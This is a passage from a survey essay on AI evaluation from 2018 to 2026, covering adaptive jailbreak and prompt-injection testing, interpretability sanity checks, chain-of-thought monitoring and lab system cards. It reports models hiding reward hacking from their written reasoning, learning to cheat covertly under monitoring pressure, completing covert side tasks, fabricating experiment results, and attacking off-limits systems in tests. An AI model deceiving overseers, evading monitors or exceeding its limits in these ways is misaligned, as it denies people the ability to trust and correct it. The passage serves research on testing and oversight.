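These filters mainly address misuse by people. Sharma and colleagues note that a constitution could also cover threats from a misaligned model, in which case the developer would use the filter to monitor the model.

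### Adaptive testing of language models

The 2018 standard of testing each defence with attacks designed for it (adaptive attacks) has carried over almost unchanged, and many defences still fail. *The Attacker Moves Second* tested 12 recent jailbreak and prompt-injection defences, from simple instructions to adversarial training, and found all of them vulnerable to adaptive attacks. *Beyond Pattern Matching* gives the success rate of those attacks as over 90%, and cites a separate study in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against each of eight prompt-injection defences.

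Adapting an attack to a defence does not always make it stronger. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested eight defences with three kinds of attack. The adaptive version did at least as well as the standard one in 16 of the 24 combinations and worse in the other eight. This supports the old advice to run several attacks and report the most successful. The paper recommends adaptive attacks as a standard part of evaluation.

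When every defence eventually fails, the time needed to break one is a useful measure of its strength. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But between two models released six months apart, the time experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose 40-fold. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as an increase from minutes to several hours.

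This progress is uneven. The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates that some developers' latest models take about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours. Jailbreaks for requests that companies have worked less hard to block may take only 10 minutes. A delay of a few hours would not stop a determined expert, but it may well stop most other people. These estimates count against the strongest reading of Rando and colleagues' claim that the field is making no progress, but they fit the paper's narrower claim that typical attacks have become harder while the worst case has barely improved.

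Adaptive evaluation counts as "adopted" because it serves the same purpose for jailbreak defences as it did for image classifiers, and testers still design their attacks after the defence is set. Cunningham and colleagues also document the link to the earlier work by citing *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* for the point that attackers find ways around defences that used to work.

### Prompt injection in the 2026 system cards

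Anthropic's cards for its 2026 models cover prompt injection under "agentic safety", the section on models that act through software tools. The card for Claude Sonnet 5 has sections on outside red teaming, adaptive attackers and a live bug bounty, and Anthropic reports that the model resists injection better than Sonnet 4.6. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. According to the review of the September card, resistance to injection improved again in Mythos 5.1.

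Digital Applied (2026), an agency that summarised the June card, reports that adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts allowed per scenario. What these rates imply depends on whether they count attempts or scenarios. If every attempt had an independent 0.41% chance, an attacker with 200 attempts would succeed at least once 56% of the time. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, Fable 5 is far safer.

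Independent tests of slightly older models gave less encouraging results. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used a language model as an attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with its default safety settings, all eventually revealed every secret the researchers had given them to protect, though Claude resisted longest.

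The researchers also compared nine defensive set-ups in more than 20,000 attacks, and every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only ordinary program code that checked each reply before the user saw it succeeded, leaking nothing in 15,000 attacks. Code can recognise a known password in a reply, but nobody knows how to write a comparable rule for harmful advice.

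## The old tests of explanation applied to new explanations, 2023 to 2026

The tests of post-hoc explanation have outlasted saliency maps, much as adaptive attacks outlasted the image defences that prompted them. Frontier labs now study their models through sparse autoencoders, the reasoning that models write before they answer, and sentences generated from activations. None of these is guaranteed to match what the model computed, so Cynthia Rudin's complaint about unfaithful explanations applies to all of them.

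### Control tasks for probes

Language researchers had their own version of the random-weights test for saliency maps. A probe may identify parts of speech from a model's activations because the model represents them, or because the probe has learned the task by itself. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to tell these apart. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "dog" might always be a 3 and "run" always a 7, and trained the probe to predict the labels. A probe that does this well must be memorising words, because the labels have no connection to anything the model learned. Their measure was the difference between the two accuracies:

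$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Suppose two probes both identify parts of speech with 97% accuracy, but one scores 93% on the random labels and the other 71%. Their selectivities are 4 and 26 points, so the second probe is much better evidence about the model. Hewitt and Liang found that the small neural networks then popular as probes had low selectivity, and that simple linear probes were more selective.

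Such baselines were badly needed because, as Saphra and Wiegreffe report, many poorly designed probing experiments seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. They add that many criticisms of probes, including the lack of causal evidence, also apply to sparse autoencoders.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

A sparse autoencoder starts from the assumption that a model represents many more concepts than it has neurons, each as a direction, with only a few active at once. It approximates an activation x as a sum of learned directions d, each multiplied by a strength z that is usually zero:

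$$x \approx \hat{x} = \sum_j z_j\, d_j$$

Training adjusts the directions, and the rule for computing the strengths, to minimise

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises a large total strength. Suppose the directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) equals 3 times the first plus 4 times the second, for a total strength of 7, or 5 times the third, for a total strength of 5. Both reconstructions are exact, so training favours the single feature because its total strength is lower.

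The features come without labels, so researchers usually show a language model the passages that activate a feature most strongly and ask it to describe the feature. A language model then uses the description to predict where the feature will be active in other text. The accuracy of these predictions is the feature's interpretability score.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied the saliency-map test to these scores in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. In a further control, they gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared, so the activations carried no consistent information about the words.

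In the largest model, the interpretability scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Reconstruction measures were also often similar for the two versions. Heap and colleagues cite the 2018 paper by Adebayo and colleagues as the source of the randomisation test and use it for the same purpose, so the test counts as adopted.

One likely reason for the result is that text is already sparse. A word such as "serendipitous" is rare, and a random network may well preserve that sparsity. A feature that is active only on "serendipitous" is easy to describe and predict, even if the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. Features from random networks tended to respond to one token or a few, while features from the later layers of trained networks responded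 to a wider range. The usual scores missed this difference.

Scores for trained and random networks do not always overlap. Random versions of the smallest Pythia model had fairly low scores, and an earlier Anthropic study of one-layer transformers found that the scores separated trained networks from random ones. Sparse autoencoders also found much more structure in trained chess-playing models than in random ones. Heap and colleagues accept that the method may find meaningful features in trained models, but they object to treating a high average score as proof.

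### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. Before doing so, they tested four autoencoder designs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. When all the features were equally common, three of the designs explained about 67% of the variance in the activations, but one of those three found only 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth design, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active features, found 99.9% of the features.

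In a more realistic version, some features were far more common than others. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the features while the others found 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. This matters for safety work because a concept such as deceiving an overseer may be rare in the data.

The researchers then trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model, and restricted some of them. The editing score in the table measures whether changing features can, for example, make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about what language Parisians speak.

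| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 to 0.74 |
| Directions kept near their random starting points | 0.79 | Up to 0.78 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.58 | 0.57 to 0.62 |
| Random, fixed rule for which inputs activate a feature | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Although the two columns come from different autoencoder designs, only the second version comes close to full training on both measures. It is less random than it sounds, because each direction only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A direction of length 1 can therefore combine a random part of length 0.8 with a learned part of length 0.6 at right angles to it. Activations in this model have 2,304 numbers, so two unrelated directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, and a learned part of 0.6 is large by comparison.

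The evidence is stronger against another common test, which measures whether a single feature can identify a concept such as a person's profession. In one setting, autoencoders with random directions scored 0.70, the same as fully trained ones. Among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing evaluation methods, not sparse autoencoders as such, much as Adebayo and colleagues had declined to condemn saliency maps.

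Users of sparse autoencoders have responded in different ways. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had released a large open collection of them, gave the method lower priority after simple linear probes did better at detecting harmful requests. Anthropic kept using them, and its *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) still called them "a valuable tool". The random baselines most weaken the case for autoencoders supported only by a high score. Anthropic's attribution graphs have somewhat stronger support, because the researchers alter features in the original model and check the effect.

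### What written reasoning leaves out

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and this text is much easier to read than a list of features. But a model can produce a convincing argument that leaves out whatever determined its answer.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 would mention a bias that had been added to the prompt when they explained their answers. In one version, the options in the worked examples were reordered so that the correct answer was always "(A)". The models then chose "(A)" more often on new questions and gave plausible reasons for choosing it. Across 13 kinds of task, such biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36%. The researchers read 426 explanations of biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

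"Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2023) used questions from BBQ, the social bias benchmark, and found that models could justify stereotyped answers without mentioning the stereotype. Samuel Bowman worked on both BBQ and this study, which links it directly to fairness research. Karvonen and Marks later found the same omission in hiring decisions.

In 2025, Anthropic ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length. The researchers asked each question with and without a hint, such as a user's opinion or an answer hidden in metadata. When the hint changed the model's answer to the hinted one, they checked whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In a separate experiment, models learned to exploit faulty reward systems on more than 99% of prompts, but in most environments they mentioned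 the exploit less than 2% of the time.

### When unfaithful reasoning still helps a monitor

Monitoring is easier than getting a complete explanation, because a monitor only has to notice that something is wrong. If a model takes a forbidden shortcut ten times, with an independent 25% chance of mentioning it each time, the chance of at least one mention is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. But the occasions may not be independent, since a model that doesn't mention the shortcut once may never mention it.

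A model can copy a hinted answer without writing anything about it, but it may be unable to do a harder task, such as a long calculation or plan, without writing down the steps. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind made this distinction in 2025 and found that models struggled to evade a monitor when they needed the written reasoning to complete the task. Low scores on hint tests are therefore weak evidence that a monitor would miss a complicated act of sabotage.

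In 2025, OpenAI researchers found that a monitor that read a model's reasoning caught more cheating on programming tasks than one that saw only its actions. But training can destroy this advantage. When the researchers penalised the model for reasoning that revealed cheating, it learned to cheat without revealing it. Although reasoning that reveals misbehaviour is good evidence of it, the absence of such reasoning is weak evidence of good behaviour, especially after this kind of training.

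By September 2026, models showed signs of better control over their reasoning. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was among its best models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected. The company took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. On LinuxArena, a test of covert side tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 22% without written reasoning and 14% with it. This fits the idea that writing out reasoning makes concealment harder, though the gap could have other causes.

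### From activations to sentences

A monitor that reads only the text a model writes can miss what the model leaves out. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic method for turning the model's activations into English.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both made from the model under study. The verbaliser takes an activation and writes a description of it. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to compute the original activation. Training works as follows:

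1. The researchers collect snippets of text and record the activation at the end of each one. Claude Opus 4.5 reads each snippet and guesses what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point.
2. They fine-tune the verbaliser to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the guesses.
3. The verbaliser then writes several descriptions of each new activation, and the reconstructor converts them back.
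4. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, while ordinary training improves the reconstructor.

The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

where h is the activation, ĥ its reconstruction and h̄ the average activation. If guessing the average gives a squared error of 0.5 and the reconstruction gives 0.2, the FVE is 0.6. It was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after step 2 and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training.

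Anthropic used the method before it released Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes replied in Russian or another language to a prompt written in English. In one such conversation, the NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the user said anything that might suggest it. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. These examples are good evidence for the explanation because they exist independently of the NLA.

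The September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 includes an analysis of the model's internals in the part on whether the alignment assessment is reliable. In one case, the model reported an experiment it had invented, and the internal evidence suggested that it knew the experiment was made up. Records of the model's actions can establish that the experiment never took place, but distinguishing a lie from an ordinary hallucination also requires evidence that the model internally represented the experiment as invented when it wrote the report, which those records can't provide.

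### How Anthropic tests the descriptions

The training objective does not require a description to be true. The two halves of an NLA could, for example, develop a private code in which the position of a comma carries information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

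Some claims in a description are about the text the model was reading. A second model can check these claims against it, and many are false. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an outside study of the method, the claims from Anthropic's natural language autoencoder (NLA) for Opus 4.6 were correct 64% of the time for general themes, 28% for named people or things, and 24% for details. For a passage about Korean history, an NLA may get the dynasty right but name a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several nearby tokens, and advise readers to look for recurring themes.

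These checks don't cover claims about the model's own plans or beliefs, which matter most in an alignment assessment. The researchers relied on two kinds of experiment for those claims.

In one experiment, researchers steered Opus 4.6 by editing an NLA's description of its activations. The model had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description suggested that it was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They used the difference between the two resulting activations as a steering vector. Adding it made the model end the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

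That vector might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely. A second example is harder to explain this way. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA descriptions did mention it. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions made odd answers more common, although the edit added no numbers. However, the model's original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

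The other kind of experiment changes something that ought to affect the model's belief. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know whether Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. They generated descriptions at 50 random points in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description referred to a test. This rule is sensitive, since with a false alarm rate of 0.1% per description it would flag about 5% of transcripts. In a sample of 50 real programming sessions, it flagged two (4%), both of which were about designing tests.

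On the evaluations, the rate exceeded 5% in 10 of 16 cases, and in 7 of those 10 the model had never mentioned being tested. Making the prompts more realistic either lowered the rate or left it unchanged. Steering the model towards or away from awareness of being tested moved the rate in the expected direction. These results are fairly good evidence that the descriptions track something about recognising tests, but they don't show that any single description is accurate. On a test in which the model could blackmail an engineer, the NLA detected awareness less often than the written reasoning revealed it, apparently because the 50 points usually missed the relevant passage.

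Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also acknowledge that the verbaliser, as a capable language model, could infer more than the activation contains. In the case of the invented experiment, it might work out that a result looked fabricated even if the original model had not. A linear probe is much less able to add its own inferences.

### False descriptions with good reconstructions

The outside study comes closest to giving NLAs a test like the one for saliency maps. It corrupts the explanations and checks whether the usual quality measure gets worse. The researchers trained NLAs on Qwen2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, and changed the initial guesses supplied by Claude.

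When every guess ended with a demand for the destruction of Carthage, reinforcement learning soon removed the sentence, because a fixed sentence carries no information about the activation. But when they told Claude to make only false statements, the NLA learned to do the same:

| Starting guesses | FVE at the end | Claims correct after step 2 | Claims correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
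| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

An NLA can therefore reconstruct activations almost equally well with descriptions that are 99.3% false. This may be partly because the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA trained only on the part of each guess that described the end of the text reached an FVE of 0.67. The false statements may also have been related closely enough to the text for the reconstructor to learn the pattern.

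The study used a small model and 20,000 documents. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE (0.61) than the study's best NLA, but far more of its claims were correct. This also supports the conclusion that good reconstruction does not establish that a description is true, just as a clear outline of a bird did not establish that a saliency map reflected the network.

A description can still reveal information that is hard to get in other ways. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) asked Qwen3 8B to infer a writer's age group or native language, or the period in which a book was written. For almost every wording of the question, the model did better with a few NLA descriptions of its own activations than with the text itself.

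### More than one circuit for the same task

Circuits have passed stricter tests than most of these explanations have, because researchers can remove the rest of the model and see whether the behaviour remains. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows that more than one circuit can pass such a test. The researchers searched GPT-2 for a circuit that completes the John-and-Mary sentences, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections.

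The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared 96 of them. Random sets of these sizes, drawn from the model's roughly 32,500 connections, would share about 46. Each circuit chose the right name 100% of the time with all other connections set to zero. Removing either circuit from the full model reduced accuracy to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. Researchers would normally take that drop as a sign that a circuit contained everything essential, but here it occurred for two circuits with little overlap. As the search continued to 20 circuits, the set of connections common to all of them kept shrinking. The smallest circuit had three connections, and for each one the researchers could find a good alternative circuit that lacked it.

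Maxime Méloux and colleagues had studied the same problem in much simpler networks in 2025. The attention dispute of 2019 was also partly about whether an explanation must be the only one possible.

Some of these circuits may be products of the search, because the software was looking for connections that would pass the tests and had an enormous number of combinations to choose from. A network with over 95% of its connections removed may also work differently from the intact one. Chen and colleagues instead think that several mechanisms normally operate side by side, and that each circuit is one of many valid accounts of the task. If they are right, a developer who disabled a circuit behind a harmful behaviour could not assume that the behaviour would stop.

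### Judging an explanation by its usefulness

In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that researchers should worry less about fully reverse-engineering a model. They should instead choose problems that matter for safety, measure progress on tasks with a clear result, and try simple methods such as prompting or linear probes before complicated ones. On this view, an explanation need not be unique or complete if it helps someone detect or fix a problem.

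Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran such a test by giving an AI auditor a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the systems that score its answers, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. The auditor had to discover the model's motive. With an NLA, it could succeed without access to the model's training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any set-up. The NLA did not, however, significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the auditor found.

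The NLA in this test started as a copy of the model under audit, so the verbaliser's weights contained some of the same hidden knowledge. A description might therefore draw on that knowledge instead of the activation. That would be a serious flaw in an explanation of a particular answer, but it makes little difference to an auditor who only wants to find the motive.

Tests of usefulness have their own weakness, which is that somebody has to know the right answer to score them. The researchers could grade the auditor only because others had planted the motive, and a motive that arose by accident might be harder to find or describe. Usefulness was also the original argument for LIME, which helped people spot crude faults in 2016 but missed the bias that Slack and colleagues later hid from it.

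## What labs report: from model cards to system cards, 2018 to 2026

Outsiders usually learn how a model did in its tests from a document its developer publishes with it. In 2018 this document was meant to be a page or two long and to show mainly how well a classifier worked for different groups of people. By 2026 it could exceed 200 pages, mostly about dangerous abilities, misbehaviour and safeguards.

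### The model card and the datasheet

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, observed that people had discovered the biases of commercial models only after companies put them to use. They proposed that every released model come with a short card under nine headings:

- Model details: who built it, when, and what type of model it is
- Intended use, including uses it is not suitable for
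- Factors: the groups of people, equipment and surroundings that may affect how well it works
- Metrics
- Evaluation data
- Training data
- Quantitative analyses: results for each factor and for combinations of factors
- Ethical considerations
- Caveats and recommendations

Combinations of traits such as age and gender matter because a fault may not show up in the averages for each trait alone. Suppose a smile detector makes 2 errors on 100 young women, 10 on 100 older women, 10 on 100 young men and 2 on 100 older men. The error rate is 6% for women, for men, for the young and for the old, but it is five times as high for older women as for older men.

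Mitchell and colleagues filled in a model card for a smile detector tested on photographs of celebrities. Its "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. Their other example was a filter for toxic comments. Its first version did badly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and a later version treated such words more fairly.

The metrics on these cards come from fairness research, and Mitchell and colleagues relate them to definitions such as equalized odds. They also suggest saliency maps, TCAV, integrated gradients and privacy methods as extras, so a single card could have covered most of the responsible AI tools of the period.

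*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed a document to accompany each dataset, modelled on the datasheets for electronic components. The document's questions cover the dataset's purpose, composition, collection, cleaning, uses, distribution and maintenance. They include which groups of people appear in the data, how much the workers who collected it were paid, and whether the people described consented and can withdraw consent. Gebru and colleagues did not want software to fill in the answers, because people who have to think about the questions may change their plans.

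Completing a datasheet is feasible for a collection of film reviews, one of the two examples in "Datasheets for Datasets". A developer with trillions of tokens of web text cannot ask every writer for consent, but it could still describe the sources, languages and filters.

### The GPT-4 system card

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a "system card" of about 60 pages. The name reflects that people use a model together with filters and usage rules, which also need testing. In a footnote, OpenAI credits model cards and earlier system cards as the inspiration.

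The GPT-4 system card covered topics from both research traditions. One part dealt with harms of representation, allocation and quality of service, terms used in fairness research, and another dealt with privacy. Others covered weapons, cybersecurity and "risky emergent behaviors". For the last of these, the nonprofit Alignment Research Center tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources. OpenAI left the model's size, its training computation and the construction of its dataset out of the technical report, citing competition and safety.

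System cards count as an adaptation of model cards. Developers still explain how they tested a model and where it fails, but they now mostly measure the risks of a whole system instead of differences between groups.

### What grew

Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, shows how far the format has moved. These are the approximate lengths of its main chapters:

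| Chapter | Pages |
|---|---|
| Introduction, including training data | 3 |
| Risk thresholds for weapons and autonomy | 31 |
| Cyber | 14 |
| Safeguards and harmlessness, including social bias | 18 |
| Agentic safety | 13 |
| Alignment assessment | 49 |
| Model welfare | 27 |
| Capabilities | 40 |

The alignment assessment alone takes up a quarter of the main text. The chapter on model welfare, which covers the model's apparent preferences and distress, has no counterpart in the 2018 proposal. Judging by the contents of Mowshowitz's review, the November 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.2 has chapters on risk thresholds, cyber, safeguards and agentic safety in the same order.

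OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days after Anthropic's September card, has separate chapters on robustness, alignment and "monitorability", meaning how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour. In one alignment test, Astra produced the last step of 54,218 programming tasks that OpenAI employees had given to earlier models. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

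### What shrank

Anthropic's description of its training data is less than a page long. The company names broad categories (public web pages, public and private datasets, and text from other models), says that it removed duplicates and filtered the data, and explains how its web crawler behaves. It does not give the size of the dataset or the share of each source or language. OpenAI's chapter on data and training describes the data in one sentence as diverse and filtered, partly to reduce personal information. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI attributes some of Astra's improved alignment to changes in the mix of its pretraining data, but the data chapter does not describe that mix.

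One kind of information about training has come back, but now to show what the model may have learned from the data. A datasheet would have recorded whose data the company used and on what terms. Anthropic's alignment assessment includes a "training data review", which examines whether the exercises used in reinforcement learning taught the model to cheat. About half of the computer-use exercises rewarded cheating or left room for it, and Anthropic withdrew them from future training until it could fix them.

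Results by group have shrunk mainly as a share of the document. Anthropic's card has about three pages on BBQ, which is longer than an entire model card was supposed to be. But an overall BBQ score combines nine attributes, so it does not show whether the model works worse for one group than another. Two multilingual tests in the capabilities chapter come closer to answering that older question, with language as a rough proxy for user groups.

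*Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem* (2026) points out that even the original model card only recommended reporting results by group. The paper proposes "Fairness Cards" that would require this. Developers would also have to report how much the results vary between repeated runs and whether the model refuses some groups more often, two measures that mattered little for a classifier such as a smile detector.

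*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 items of information that a developer could publish. Many of the items on data resemble questions from a datasheet, such as where each kind of data came from and what the people who produced it were paid. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Training data and training computation were among the least transparent topics, but most companies published tests of capabilities and risks.

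The 17-point fall in the average score overstates how much the leading labs changed. Anthropic's score fell by 5 points, Google's by 6 and OpenAI's by 14. Wan and colleagues revised the items in 2025 and added companies such as xAI, which scored 14. In 2024 every company had submitted its own report, often with new information, but in 2025 the researchers had to gather the information on six companies themselves, including Anthropic. Still, some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training computation and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

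Companies can be open about their models, since IBM scored 95, but the labs with frontier models have stopped using datasheets to describe their pretraining data.

### Which tools affect a release

A test can appear in a system card without affecting whether the company releases the model. The table covers the four families of responsible AI tools in the two September cards. The last column shows whether the labs connect the results to the risk thresholds that determine what safeguards a model needs.

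| Family | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Connection to a risk threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Analysis of the model's internals, within the alignment assessment (chapter 6) | Monitoring of written reasoning (chapters 8 and 9) | Indirect, as evidence about alignment |
| Fairness | BBQ and paired political prompts (chapter 4) | Not among the seven main safety points in the overview | None stated |
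| Privacy | Filtering and removal of duplicates (chapter 1) | Filtering of personal information (chapter 2) | None stated |
| Robustness | Attacks on the cyber safeguards (chapter 3); prompt injection (chapter 5) | Jailbreaks and prompt injection (chapter 5) | Direct, where release depends on safeguards |

Robustness has the most influence on release decisions, far more than any BBQ score, because both labs will release a model with dangerous abilities if they think its safeguards are strong enough. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. Partly because of these scores, the company treats the model as able to help people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons. It released Fable 5.1 with a bug bounty, classifiers that block such help, and plans to respond quickly to new jailbreaks.

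Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which requires safeguards even for use inside OpenAI. The company paused internal work that did not yet comply.

OpenAI also gives more detail about Astra's robustness training than it did before the release. It used adversarial training against an automated attacker called GPT-Red to make the model resist prompt injection. In its tests of known jailbreaks, half of the prompts came from an attacker not used in training, which guards against the narrow robustness that Mądry and colleagues found in 2017. On an outside benchmark of prompt injections, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against Astra in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

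Evidence about alignment also affects release decisions, but less mechanically. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning revealed less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning had, and that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when told to. It released the model anyway, largely because results on its alignment tests had improved. A better result in one chapter of a system card can therefore outweigh a worse one in another, and readers have to trust the company's judgement.

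For Gemini 3 Pro, released in late 2025, Google published a model card and a separate report under its Frontier Safety Framework. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* examines both. The model card keeps several of the 2018 headings, such as intended use and training data, and the framework report covers severe risks such as weapons and cyberattacks. Google's practice is therefore closest to the original format, although it reports the results tied to its risk thresholds separately.

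### What a public card cannot show

Mitchell and colleagues warned in 2018 that a model card is only as reliable as the people who write it, and also recommended outside audits and adversarial testing. Researchers in Norway tested how far that warning applies to system cards by comparing Anthropic's June 2026 card with four of its earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises the comparison.

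They found that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, because these depended on internal software, large computing budgets or settings that customers cannot use. OpenAI and Google had similar problems. Anthropic published more than either about how its models compared with competitors' and about contamination (test questions ending up in the training data), though it had stopped disclosing some details about the latter. Wan and colleagues had found in 2025 that no company adequately reported how far its training data overlapped with its tests.

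The Norwegian researchers' most serious criticism was that Anthropic reported declines in safety under a reassuring headline. According to the June card, the UK AI Security Institute found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Resistance to prompt injection and the handling of self-harm had also become worse. The researchers saw a similar pattern in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. Their finding on prompt injection seems to contradict Anthropic's claim of a record low attack rate for the same model on Gray Swan's benchmark. Both could be true, since the labs test several kinds of attack and a model can improve on one while getting worse on another.

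Outside testers can correct some of this. In OpenAI's own test with planted targets, Astra never attacked systems that were off limits. The UK institute then simulated hard cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they were more explicit. It often considered that the setting might be simulated, so these rates may not apply to real systems. Apollo Research, which had only three days to test Astra, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way, because Astra so often mentioned that it was being tested.

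Labs can also change a card after releasing it. Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI added a warning that a lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable. Anthropic corrected its June card within two days, partly because some charts had the wrong model's name.

Internal practice is even harder to infer, because a lab may run a test without publishing the result or publish a result that nobody used. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* concludes that the public gets a summary of the company's judgement and can only partly trace it to the record behind the decision.

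### Responsible AI teams, 2022 to 2024

By then, some of the people who had promoted model cards and datasheets no longer worked at the large companies. Timnit Gebru left Google in December 2020 after a dispute over a research paper (she says the company fired her), and Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell two months later.

Other companies then cut or broke up whole teams. Twitter laid off most of its machine-learning ethics team in November 2022. In March 2023, the news site Platformer reported that Microsoft had eliminated its ethics and society team, though the company kept its Office of Responsible AI. Meta broke up its responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of the staff to generative AI. Early in 2024, *Wired* reported that Google was splitting up the team that reviewed products against its AI Principles.

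These changes coincided with a decline in the labs' reporting of fairness results, but the evidence that they caused it is weak. Twitter had no frontier model, and Microsoft and Google continued to publish responsible AI reports. OpenAI also dissolved an alignment team in May 2024, the "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future AI systems.

### Legal duties to publish

System cards were voluntary at first, but the law now requires some of their contents. Anthropic's September card lists California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models among the rules it has to meet.

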